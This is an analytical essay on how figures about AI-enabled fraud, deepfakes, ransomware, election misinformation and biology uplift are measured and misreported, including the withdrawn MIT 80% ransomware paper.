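People who lose money to a scam can rarely tell whether the scammer used AI. Even so, articles about AI fraud often cite four figures together, each from a different kind of source. In a survey, one in four adults said they had encountered an AI voice scam. Deepfake attempts rose 3,000% in a year among one company's customers. AI fraud is forecast to cost Americans $40 billion by 2027, and in complaints to the FBI, they reported losing $893 million to it in 2025.

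### One in four adults

The security software company McAfee commissioned an online survey of 7,054 adults in seven countries in April 2023. McAfee's *Beware the Artificial Impostor* (2023) gives the question as "Have you or someone you know experienced an AI Voice Scam?" Ten percent said it had happened to them, and another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew. McAfee wrote in its press release that a quarter of adults "had previously experienced" such a scam, although it gave the breakdown in the same sentence.

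Asking about acquaintances inflates the total, because a victim's sister, neighbour and colleague can all report the same phone call. The breakdown also allows a rough check on the 10%. Suppose each respondent would have heard about a scam aimed at any of ten friends and relatives. If scammers had targeted one adult in ten, about 65% of respondents should have known a target. The 15% who did would imply a rate of about 1.6%. Many targets keep quiet, so the true rate could be higher, but the two answers are hard to reconcile.

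The timing is also hard to believe. McAfee described voice cloning as a threat that emerged in the first months of 2023, and the survey ended on 19 April. By then 14% of American respondents said they had been targets, and 77% of victims across all seven countries said they had lost money. If that 77% rate held in the United States, about one in nine American adults had already lost money to a cloned voice.

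Respondents had little way of knowing whether a voice was cloned. In the same survey, 70% doubted or didn't know whether they could tell a clone from a real voice. They may have been right to doubt it, since Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which people correctly identified AI-generated voices only about 60% of the time. Scammers also pretended to be grandchildren in trouble long before they had AI, and a frightened grandparent may mistake a scammer's voice for the grandchild's even if the two sound nothing alike.

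One of the best-known cases shows how uncertain it can be whether scammers used AI. Jennifer DeStefano received a ransom call in which she heard what she was sure was her daughter sobbing, but her daughter was safe. DeStefano told AARP, an organisation for older Americans, that she learned about AI voice scams during the call, from another mother who had heard about them from the emergency operator. The scammers may well have cloned the daughter's voice, but this was an inference from similar cases.

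Errors in survey answers matter more when the crime is rare. According to Florêncio and Herley, if 1% of people have experienced something and another 1% habitually make things up, up to half of the positive answers may be invented. Victims may also be more willing than others to answer a survey. This probably helps explain why the research firm Gartner, in a 2007 phishing survey, estimated that the share of people who fell victim was about ten times as high as other methods suggested.

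### Why surveys are worse at measuring losses

McAfee didn't turn its survey answers into a national total. Such a total would have the same problem as most estimates of cybercrime losses, where a few large, unverified answers dominate. In an example from Florêncio and Herley, if one person in a sample of 1,000 reports losing $50,000, that answer adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. Exaggerations don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

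In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission threw out two implausible answers to a survey on identity theft. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. The commission's published estimates still varied widely, falling from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006, then rising to $54 billion in 2008.

McAfee's American sample had 1,009 people, and about 140 of them said they had been targets. Each respondent represented roughly 257,000 adults, so one person who lost $15,000 would add almost $4 billion to a national estimate of losses.

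### 62% of organisations

Companies should be better than individuals at recognising deepfakes, since some record calls and employ security staff. Gartner's *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders and found that 62% of organisations had experienced at least one deepfake attack in the previous 12 months; 43% reported an incident in an audio call and 37% in a video call. Gartner didn't say how respondents had established that AI was involved, or how many attacks succeeded.

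"At least one" is also a poor measure of how common attacks are. Suppose each employee has a one in 10,000 chance of receiving a deepfake call each year. A company with 10,000 employees then has a 63% chance of at least one such call. Gartner's 62% could therefore mean that such calls are very rare, or that some companies receive them every day. The figure also can't rise much further, even if attacks increase tenfold.

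The same page gives another 62%, the share of business executives in a 2024 survey who *expected* deepfakes to create at least some costs or complications in the next three years.

### Growth of thousands of per cent

Identity-checking companies can count deepfakes through the checks they run, without relying on anyone's memory. When a customer opens a bank account online, such a company compares a selfie or short video with a passport or identity card, and its software looks for signs of forgery. Onfido (2023) announced that there were 31 times as many deepfakes in 2023 as in 2022, a rise of 3,000%. It gave no starting number, so deepfakes could have risen from 0.1% to 3.1% of fraud attempts, or from 1% to 31%.

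Onfido's data came from its own clients, just over 1,000 businesses. According to its announcement, most fraud was still crude, and over 80% of attacks on its face checks were made by filming a video on another screen. Onfido also said that a new fraud laboratory had improved its detection of biometric fraud ninefold in six months. It didn't say how much of the increase in deepfakes came from better detection. If the ninefold improvement applied to deepfakes and fell entirely between the two years Onfido compared, actual attempts would have grown only about 3.4 times.

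Entrust, its later owner, published a figure closer to a count. *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes Amid 244% Surge* implies about 105,000 attempts a year among the "millions" of identity checks the company carries out. If it carries out ten million checks a year, about 1% involve a deepfake.

Signicat, a European competitor, did publish its starting share, but its figures are inconsistent. According to Fintech News Switzerland, deepfakes rose from 0.1% of fraud attempts in 2021 to 6.5% in 2024, an increase of 2,137%. But that rise is an increase of 6,400%, and rounding can't explain the difference. The 2,137% might describe the number of deepfakes instead of their share, but then total fraud attempts would have had to fall by about two-thirds, while Signicat was warning that fraud was increasing.

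Signicat's *42.5% of fraud attempts are now AI-driven* (2024) gives a much larger share, but for a category that apparently includes far more than deepfakes. The company surveyed 1,206 fraud managers, so the 42.5% may reflect what they believed rather than what software detected.

Even shares with a stated denominator are hard to compare. Sumsub, another identity-checking company, put deepfakes at 7% of identity fraud attempts in 2024, according to Carrier Management (2024). Two years later, LexisNexis Risk Solutions' *One in every 100 identity check failures involves a deepfake document, image* (2026) put them at 1% of identity check failures. These figures don't show that deepfakes became rarer, because the companies have different clients and use different denominators. Honest customers with blurred photographs can fail identity checks too, which would make the second denominator larger.

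An average can also hide which types of fraud are growing. Shufti, which sells similar checks, projected in 2026 that deepfake identity fraud would rise 495% in a year. According to the breakdown in Security Management, AI-made documents were 11.9% of the 2025 total, and Shufti expected them to increase about 40 times. Wholly synthetic faces were 42.3%, and it expected those to grow by 73%. Together these two account for almost the entire increase. The forecast therefore implies that face swaps and live video deepfakes would barely grow, though someone who read only the headline would probably expect them to drive the increase.

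Several competing companies, with different software and clients, have found more deepfakes each year. They all profit from alarm, but it would be surprising if they were all wrong that deepfakes are increasing.

### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024 the consultancy Deloitte predicted that generative AI "could enable fraud losses" of $40 billion in the United States by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure almost certainly covers all fraud, whether or not it involved AI. Deloitte based its forecast on the types of fraud that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) tracks, and total losses reported to IC3 in 2023 were $12.5 billion. The FBI had no category for AI-related complaints that year.

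Deloitte's wording is ambiguous, and others have read it differently. Auto Finance News reported that "losses tied to gen AI" would rise from $12.3 billion to $40 billion, while Quartz described the same numbers as US banking losses from fraud. A later Deloitte article (2024) describes the figures more clearly as fraud losses in the United States.

To make the forecast, Deloitte's staff gave each of 26 types of fraud a score for its exposure to generative AI, then assumed growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios. Biometric Update puts the conservative result at about $22 billion, a figure that people seldom quote. The published growth rate of 32% a year would lead to $37 billion in 2027, so $40 billion also seems to involve some rounding up.

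The forecast of total losses has been close so far. Growth of 32% a year implies $21.4 billion for 2025, and people reported $20.9 billion to IC3. But this is little evidence of AI's effect, because reported losses had grown by about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. Deloitte was therefore predicting slower growth than had already occurred without generative AI. To estimate what AI added, Deloitte would have needed to publish a forecast of losses without AI and subtract it from the total.

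Deloitte's forecast for email fraud looks less accurate. In its aggressive scenario, losses from AI-enabled email fraud could reach about $11.5 billion by 2027. In 2025, businesses and individuals reported about $3 billion in losses from business email fraud, with or without AI. If Deloitte meant a yearly total, even total losses from business email fraud would have to nearly double in both 2026 and 2027 to reach that figure.

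### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to count complaints related to AI. It lists 22,364 of them, with losses of $893 million, out of about one million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses overall. A complaint counts as AI-related if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". This makes the label easy to apply, but the count depends on what victims noticed and chose to write down.

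| Type of complaint | Total losses in 2025 | Losses where the complaint mentions AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email fraud | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and similar scams | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Job scams | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Counterfeiting and intellectual property | $27 million | $10 million | 38% |
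| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |

Victims can't see most uses of AI. Someone who exchanges messages with a supposed financial adviser for three months can't tell whether a person or a chatbot wrote them. The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million in investment fraud reported as involving AI and the total of more than $8 billion demonstrates that many victims don't realise AI was involved. This may be true, but the same gap would appear if scammers had used no AI in the remaining cases.

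Some complaints may also mention AI even though the criminal never used it. The count would include a victim who paid for a fake "AI trading robot", and it might include an artist who accuses an AI company of copying pictures. Complaints like the artist's could help explain the high share for intellectual property, though that share is based on only 63 complaints.

News coverage has made the label sound more certain than it is. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* describes the $632 million as "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". The true total is probably higher, because most victims never complain and many uses of AI are invisible. But the $893 million would be a strict minimum only if somebody had confirmed the use of AI in each case.

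The FBI data also suggest that voice cloning accounts for a small share of losses. Reported losses from "distress" scams, in which the caller pretends to be a relative in trouble, were just over $5 million, less than 1% of the AI-related total. Most of that total comes from investment fraud. Distress scams may be especially under-reported, since a grandparent who has lost $2,000 may be too embarrassed to contact the FBI.

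A few large losses can dominate complaint totals, even though these totals don't scale up one exaggerated answer to a whole population as survey estimates do. In January 2024, an employee in Hong Kong sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. One loss of that size in the United States would have nearly doubled the $30 million in AI-related business email fraud reported for 2025.

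### How officials and campaigners used the figures

In his April 2025 speech *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, told bankers that deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold over three years. This figure may come from Signicat's similar figure of 2,137%, a 22-fold rise. An Investing.com news story, *Fed’s Barr warns deepfakes pose growing cybersecurity risk to banks* (2025), then described the attacks as "deepfake-related fraud", although an attack that a bank blocks costs its customers nothing.

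According to ICBA (2025), a trade group for community banks, Barr wanted banks to consider facial recognition, voice analysis and behavioural biometrics, which identify people by habits such as how they type. Banking Dive reported that he also suggested "appropriate updates to guidance and regulation". Banks have good reason to improve their checks if criminals can imitate a customer cheaply. But a regulator can't use a twentyfold increase to decide how much banks should spend without knowing the starting level.

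Vendor figures can also be recorded as incidents. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists Onfido's report as an incident in *AI-Driven Deepfake Fraud Surges, Prompting Defensive Innovation* (2023), and an article about Barr's speech as another in *Fed Warns* (2025). A count that treats each entry as a separate case of fraud would therefore include a vendor's report and an article about a speech.

*The Scam Economy*, published in July 2026 by the campaign group Consumer Federation of America, estimates the "true" cost of AI-enabled crime at $6.3 billion. It multiplies the FBI's total by about seven because only about 14% of fraud victims in a 2017 survey had reported to law enforcement (1/0.14 ≈ 7.1). The calculation assumes that victims report AI-related fraud as often as they reported other fraud in 2017, and that those who don't report lose as much on average as those who do. People with small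 losses may be less likely to report, which would make 7.1 too high. But some of the 14% told only their local police, which would make it too low for complaints to IC3.

The Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) says AI fraud "added another $6.3 billion", but the $148 billion already includes that amount, because the FBI applies the AI label to complaints about investment fraud and other crimes. In the same release, Senator Mark Kelly cites the group's report in support of the Senior Chatbot Protection Act, which would make companies disclose when customers are talking to AI. Older people may benefit from that rule, but the $6.3 billion is weak evidence for it, because most of the reported losses behind the estimate come from investment scams, and criminals are unlikely to obey a disclosure law.

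### Choosing a figure for a decision

Many decisions about fraud don't require an estimate of how much of it involves AI:

| Decision | Most useful evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to warn families about cloned voices | Known cases, and McAfee's finding that 36% of adults had never heard of these scams | Little, because a warning is cheap |
| Whether a bank should add deepfake checks | Deepfakes as a share of the bank's own identity checks | Deepfakes that passed, and honest customers whom the software rejected |
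| How many fraud investigators to hire | FBI complaints and losses for each type of fraud, whether or not they mention AI | Victims who never complain |
| Whether AI is increasing losses from fraud | None of the four figures | Cases that investigators have examined for AI, and an estimate of losses without it |

To estimate the share of fraud complaints that involve AI, investigators could examine a random sample each year, including any messages and recordings the victims saved. If they found signs of AI in 100 of 1,000 cases, the estimate would be 10%, give or take about two percentage points, though it would miss uses that left no trace. Comparing the FBI's AI-related totals from year to year will be less reliable, because as more people hear about voice cloning and chatbots, more victims will mention AI in their complaints, even if scammers use it no more than before.

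## The withdrawn claim that 80% of ransomware attacks use AI

Ransomware locks a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them. In April 2025, a working paper from the security company Safe Security and Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, a research group at MIT's business school, claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks. MIT withdrew the paper about seven months later. The researchers had counted every attack by gangs they believed to be using AI, without establishing whether AI played a part in any particular attack.

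### How the paper arrived at 80.83%

Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, attributed 2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%, to "threat actors utilizing AI". They describe no test for AI use in an individual attack, but their tables of attacks by gang make the method fairly clear:

| Gang | Attacks in 2024 | Attacks counted as AI-enabled |
|---|---|---|
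| LockBit | 815 | 815 |
| RansomHub | 548 | 548 |
| Akira | 314 | 314 |
| ALPHV and BlackBasta | 344 | 344 |
| Cactus, DragonForce and FunkSec | 251 | 251 |
| Play | 340 | 0 |
| Medusa | 199 | 0 |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 |

The totals match exactly, so Siegel and colleagues must have classified whole gangs rather than individual attacks, counting every attack by eight gangs and none by the other two. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins described their criterion as whether a gang was "known to use AI for anything in any capacity". They never set a threshold for how much AI a gang had to use.

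The paper's evidence about the gangs was also weak. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, the footnotes cite general overviews by the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. For Akira, they cite a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title. This is a prediction about the following year, but the count includes all 314 of Akira's attacks in 2024. Of the eight sources, only the one on FunkSec has a title reporting that the gang had already used AI. FunkSec carried out 74 of the attacks, or 2.6%.

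The denominator was also too narrow. Siegel and colleagues call the 2,811 attacks "total recorded ransomware events", but ten gangs carried out all of them. S-RM, a company that helps victims respond to attacks, dealt with 58 gangs in 2024 and 67 in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026). Siegel and colleagues also contradict themselves. One table lists all ten gangs, including Play and Medusa, as "AI-associated", which would make the share 100%. Elsewhere they write that the ten gangs carried out almost 80% of all ransomware attacks, which is different from claiming that 80% of attacks use AI.

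The paper gives 2,811 attacks as the total for 2024 in one place and for 2023 and 2024 combined in another. Its table lists another 2,751 attacks in 2023, so the total for both years would be 5,562. The same method applied to 2023 alone gives an AI share of 82.2%, slightly higher than in 2024, so the data don't show that AI use was growing.

Finally, the paper counts ordinary automation as AI. Siegel and colleagues present WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of malware that spread by themselves in 2017, as examples of "AI-powered" attacks. They also treat setting a ransom according to the victim's finances as a sign of AI, though this requires only simple arithmetic.

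### Why counting gangs can't measure AI use

Suppose ten gangs commit 100 attacks each, and eight of the gangs have used a chatbot once to translate an email. If every attack by those eight gangs is counted as AI-driven, the total is 800 of 1,000 attacks, or 80%, even if AI played no part in any of them.

If those eight gangs started using AI in every attack, the result a year later would still be 80%. It would rise to 100% if the other two each used AI to translate a single email. So the method can miss a large change in how criminals work, or show one when almost nothing has changed.

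Let p be the share of the eight named gangs' attacks in which AI played a part, and q the same share for Play and Medusa. The true share for the paper's 2,811 attacks is then

0.808p + 0.192q

Siegel and colleagues in effect set p to 100% and q to zero. The true share was 4% if p was 5% and q was zero, and about 42% if p was 50% and q was 10%. Nothing in the paper helps a reader choose between these values.

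The share of ransomware attacks that use AI also depends on what counts as use. A criminal might use a chatbot to polish a ransom note, write the malware, or break into the network with little human help. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* argues that the leading gangs already have skilled programmers, so AI is more likely to help them check code, research targets or deceive employees. Defenders would prepare differently for each of these uses, but a single percentage for "AI-driven" attacks combines them all.

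### From "threat actors utilizing AI" to "powered by AI"

The paper's summary makes a stronger claim than its main text. The main text attributes 80.83% of attacks to gangs that use AI, but according to the summary, AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". The research group went further in MIT CAMS's *Newsletter #59* (2025), announcing that the researchers had been "able to determine that 80% of ransomware attacks are now powered by AI".

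MIT Sloan then promoted the paper in an article titled "80 percent of ransomware attacks now use artificial intelligence", according to Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. Trade publications repeated the claim in September 2025. Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, put the business school's name in the headline, and Security Boulevard's *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks* (2025) also applied the figure to attacks instead of gangs. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, said the statistic "isn't theoretical" and described criminals deploying AI agents that could run whole campaigns on their own.

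MIT's name made the figure look like independent research, but two of the four authors worked for Safe Security. Techzine reported that the company was funding the collaboration and that two MIT professors sat on its board. The paper recommends AI tools for assessing cyber risk and cites in support a page on Safe Security's website about how the company is transforming the field. These links were a good reason to check the method before repeating the figure.

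Siegel and colleagues also altered a statistic from another source. They write that "AI-generated phishing emails" have increased by over 1,000% since 2022, citing a press release from SlashNext, an email security company. The title of the press release gives a 1,265% increase in phishing emails since the launch of ChatGPT, without limiting it to emails written by AI.

### Criticism and withdrawal

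The security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). He said that it described almost every major gang as using AI but gave no evidence, and that the description was wrong for many gangs he monitored. Hutchins, who had also tracked several of the gangs professionally, agreed.

The two researchers' point about missing evidence is stronger than their claim that the gangs didn't use AI. Someone who monitors a gang sees its malware, its targets and some of its messages, but may not see a member asking a chatbot for help with an email. Neither researcher published a count of his own, but the burden of proof was on the paper because it made a precise claim.

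Both critics also pointed out that the paper discusses malware and gangs that had disappeared years earlier, such as Emotet. This was embarrassing, but it didn't affect the 80.83% figure. Those names appear only as examples of what ransomware can do, and all the attacks counted came from the ten gangs in the table.

Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont adding that companies responding to attacks mostly find familiar causes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. This is useful evidence about how criminals get in, but it can't rule out AI at other stages of an attack, or even at entry, since a criminal can use AI to find an unpatched device.

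By early November 2025, MIT had taken the paper down and promised an updated version. Siegel told reporters that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. These points were much more modest than the paper's subtitle, *When 80% of Ransomware Attacks are AI-Driven*. The paper gave its figure to two decimal places, but it can't have measured AI use that precisely if researchers still needed a way to measure it.

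MIT Sloan also changed the title of its article and removed the figure. In May 2026, an editor's note on the article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, still described the paper as "being updated following recent reviews". No revised version appears to have come out since. Pixel Envy noticed that the same TechRadar writer had covered both the claim and its withdrawal, but that the first story had neither a correction nor a link to the second.

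The 80% figure doesn't seem to have appeared in official documents in 2026, perhaps partly because it was withdrawn only about two months after it became widely known.

### A new 84% in 2026

In October 2026, CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The figure came from a survey by Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that control who can log in to a network. Anyone who remembered the 80% figure could easily have mistaken the new one for confirmation of it, or for a small increase.

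Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) states that 84% of *attacks* "weaponized AI in some way", while the CBS story describes attacks experienced by 84% of surveyed *victims*. The two percentages can be very different because 69% of the respondents had been targets more than once in the previous year. If 100 victims suffered three attacks each, and 84 of them noticed AI in one attack each, AI would have featured in 28% of the attacks. On the same page, Semperis reports that 40% of respondents were victims of an "AI-based ransomware attack". That definition may be narrower, and some respondents may not have been victims at all, but a headline writer could have chosen either number.

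*Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) covered another survey with the same basic weakness. Like fraud victims, the respondents may have been unable to tell whether the criminals used AI, let alone how well the attack would have gone without it.

### What investigators have found since

The paper's flaws remove one piece of evidence that criminals often used AI in 2024, but they don't show that criminals rarely used it. They show even less about 2026. Since the paper, AI models have become much better at hacking, and investigators have begun to find individual attacks that used AI.

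The best examples of AI use in ransomware in 2025 were isolated cases. Infosecurity Magazine names FunkSec, a group that had probably used generative AI to help develop its malware, and PromptLock, a program that uses an OpenAI open-weight model to write malicious scripts while it runs. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* describes PromptLock as a clunky proof of concept. The company judged overall that language models speed up criminals' work without revolutionising it.

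A more serious case followed on 3 November 2026, when the security company Bitdefender published its investigation of an attack on European schools by the 3AM ransomware gang. Baciu reports in *3AM Hits European Schools* that a person at a keyboard carried out some of the operation and an AI agent working in a loop carried out other parts. Baciu calls it "the first case of this kind we have investigated". Woollacott (2026) reported it the next day in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*.

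This is much better evidence than either percentage, because the investigators examined what happened in a particular attack. It also makes Sivesind's September 2025 description of AI agents routinely running ransomware campaigns look very unlikely. If most attacks had worked that way in 2024, a large security company is unlikely to have found its first such case, even a hybrid one, more than a year later. But one company sees only some attacks, and simpler uses of AI, such as drafting a convincing email, leave far fewer traces.

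S-RM's data are broader, covering over 800 incidents of all kinds that the company handled in 2025. DLA Piper notes in its summary that both attackers and defenders were adopting AI. This supports Siegel's claim that AI use is growing, but it doesn't show what share of ransomware attacks involve AI.

Changes in how attacks begin are harder to interpret. SecureWorld's *The Evolution of Ransomware in 2026* (2026) cites a 2026 survey of victims by the security company Sophos, in which malicious emails and phishing caused half of ransomware attacks. The share that began with a software vulnerability fell from 32% to 18%. AI-written emails could have contributed to this shift, but so could faster patching.

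Bob McArdle of the security company TrendAI predicted in November 2026 that AI would make ransomware more dangerous and profitable within a year (Coker, 2026, *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*). AI use could also become harder to observe as it spreads. SentinelOne expects the more capable gangs to run open-weight models on their own machines, where no AI company can see what they are doing.

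Ransomware is a serious problem whatever AI's share turns out to be. The average victim in the Sophos survey spent $1.7 million on recovery, not counting any ransom. Many of the best defences are also the same either way, including those Siegel and colleagues themselves recommend, such as fixing unpatched software, poor configurations and stolen passwords. The 80% figure mattered more to a company deciding whether to spend its next million dollars on backups or AI-powered defences.

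A firm like S-RM could produce a more useful estimate by sorting its cases into those with clear signs of AI, those where investigators can reasonably rule it out, and those with too little evidence to tell. If 40 of 800 cases showed clear signs and 560 had too little evidence, the share of attacks that used AI would be between 5% and 75%. Investigators could narrow that range by recording which stages of each attack they had enough evidence to judge.

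## Low estimates of misuse and how long they held: elections, biology and hacking

In late 2024, two Princeton researchers examined 78 known uses of AI in that year's elections and judged that half weren't meant to deceive. In the summer of 2025, novices in a biology laboratory did no significantly better with AI than without it. Until April 2026, no AI model had completed the British government's simulated attack on a small company network. These results were reassuring and described the evidence fairly at the time. But they apply to particular elections and models, and later ones have been very different.

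### The elections of 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases from WIRED's list of known uses of AI for political content in elections around the world. They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. These included satire, translated speeches and chatbots' wrong answers to honest questions. Another four were financial scams using politicians' likenesses, which leaves 35 attempts to deceive voters. They also estimated what each deceptive item would have cost to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars.

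The News Literacy Project catalogued misinformation about the US election and found "cheap fakes", misleading pictures or recordings made without AI, seven times as often as AI-generated content. One cheap fake slowed down Kamala Harris's speech so that she seemed to slur her words. In Bangladesh, cheap fakes were over 20 times as common as deepfakes.

The 78 cases are the ones that reporters noticed, so they can't show how common election deepfakes were. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that many might be missing but noted that another worldwide list, which began in September 2023, had only 133 entries. A later dataset suggests that both lists missed a lot. For *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) collected 231 deepfake images, videos and audio clips from the US presidential election alone, between May and December 2024. That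 is about three times WIRED's worldwide total, although one entry on WIRED's list may cover several items.

The finding that half of the uses were harmless is also uncertain. A candidate who uses AI to translate a speech has little reason to hide it, but someone who fakes an opponent's voice has more. Deceptive uses were probably more common among unrecorded cases than among recorded ones.

### Canada in April 2025

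In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) measured the prevalence of deepfakes instead of collecting known cases. They used election-related searches to gather 187,778 posts with images from X, Bluesky and Reddit between 24 and 29 April 2025, a period that included the 28 April vote. They then ran every image through detection software, which flagged 5.86% of the posts as deepfakes. The rate was 7.9% on X, 3.3% on Reddit and 2.2% on Bluesky.

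The researchers used "deepfake" for any AI-generated image, including art and memes. Of the flagged posts, 49.4% were non-political or harmless. On X, deepfakes received 0.52% of all views, and politically harmful ones received 0.12%.

Unlike most companies that publish deepfake statistics, Livernoche and colleagues measured their detector's error rates. On 1,220 images from the same platforms that people had checked by hand, it caught 77.9% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the real pictures. An estimate of the true share is therefore

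(flagged share − 0.008) / (0.779 − 0.008)

This gives 6.6% overall, slightly more than the published figure, as the researchers expected. The share on X rises from 7.9% to about 9%, but on Bluesky it falls from 2.2% to 1.8%, because fakes were so rare there that about a third of the flags would have been wrong. These corrections are rough, since the 0.8% comes from only eight or nine mistakes.

The study is good evidence that AI-generated pictures attracted little attention on X that week. It didn't cover video or sound, and it left out reposts and accounts with fewer than 100 followers. It also found that realistic fabricated images, the kind most likely to fool someone, were less common but received more views than most other political deepfakes.

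### The US midterms of November 2026

The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted AI-made campaign ads several times during 2026. The first two 2026 counts below come from its *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). The third count and the 2024 figure come from Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

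| Period | Ads identified as made at least partly with AI | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 campaigns | not given | under $50,000 |
| 2026 campaigns, up to May | 33 | about $20 million |
| Up to 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Up to 11 October | 220 | more than $137 million |

After the election, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total.

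The group finds these ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and its staff's own viewing, and says its totals are undercounts. It may have looked harder in 2026 than in 2024, but that can't explain most of the increase. Even if the group had missed 99% of the spending in 2024, the true total would have been under $5 million, and the 2026 total would still be at least 37 times as large.

The totals don't measure deception, because an ad counts even if AI only replaced stock footage of a handshake. At the other extreme, an ad for Republican Senate candidate Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender. Talarico called the ad lying, but Kapoor and Narayanan would have had to decide whether it was deception or satire. Nobody has published such a judgement for all 220 ads,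 although the group found in September that 69% of the ads it had identified carried no AI disclaimer.

The conclusion that AI fakes were rare and cheap fakes far more common may still be right about 2024, but it may not hold for American campaigns now. The seven-to-one ratio of cheap fakes to AI fakes would disappear if AI fakes became seven times as common and cheap fakes stayed the same. Spending on AI-made ads has grown far more than sevenfold, though ads are only one source of misinformation.

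Kapoor and Narayanan argued more broadly that AI would change little because it makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute. This is less reassuring when the producer is a campaign that already pays for an audience. The 220 ads found by October were backed by an average of more than $600,000 each. Their other argument, that people mostly accept false claims that fit what they already believe, whether or not AI made them, has held up better. The ad totals don't contradict it, and they don't show that AI changed any result. Ten days before the vote, Dale Leal wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) that the electoral and social impact was yet to be seen.

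### A trial with 153 novices

Biologists and governments worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Many earlier tests measured how well AI models answered biology questions, which can't show whether a beginner would succeed in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

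The main measure was how many people completed a core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference is far too small to be statistically significant, but AI may still have made a difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 in every 1,000 novices would succeed without AI, that range is consistent with anywhere from about 16 to about 172 succeeding with it.

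The trial therefore makes it unlikely that these models tripled novices' chances of success, but they could still have doubled them. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Far fewer people succeeded, which left the trial much less able to detect an effect. They calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A new trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

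Other results suggest that AI helped a little. On one of the three core tasks, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40%, though the uncertainty range included no effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

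The models were current when the trial began, and included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 arrived four days before it ended. By the paper's publication on 18 February 2026, companies had released newer models, including some specialised in biology. Hong and colleagues put "mid-2025" in the title and warned that their result might not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. Shortening the result to "AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory" leaves out both the date and the warning.

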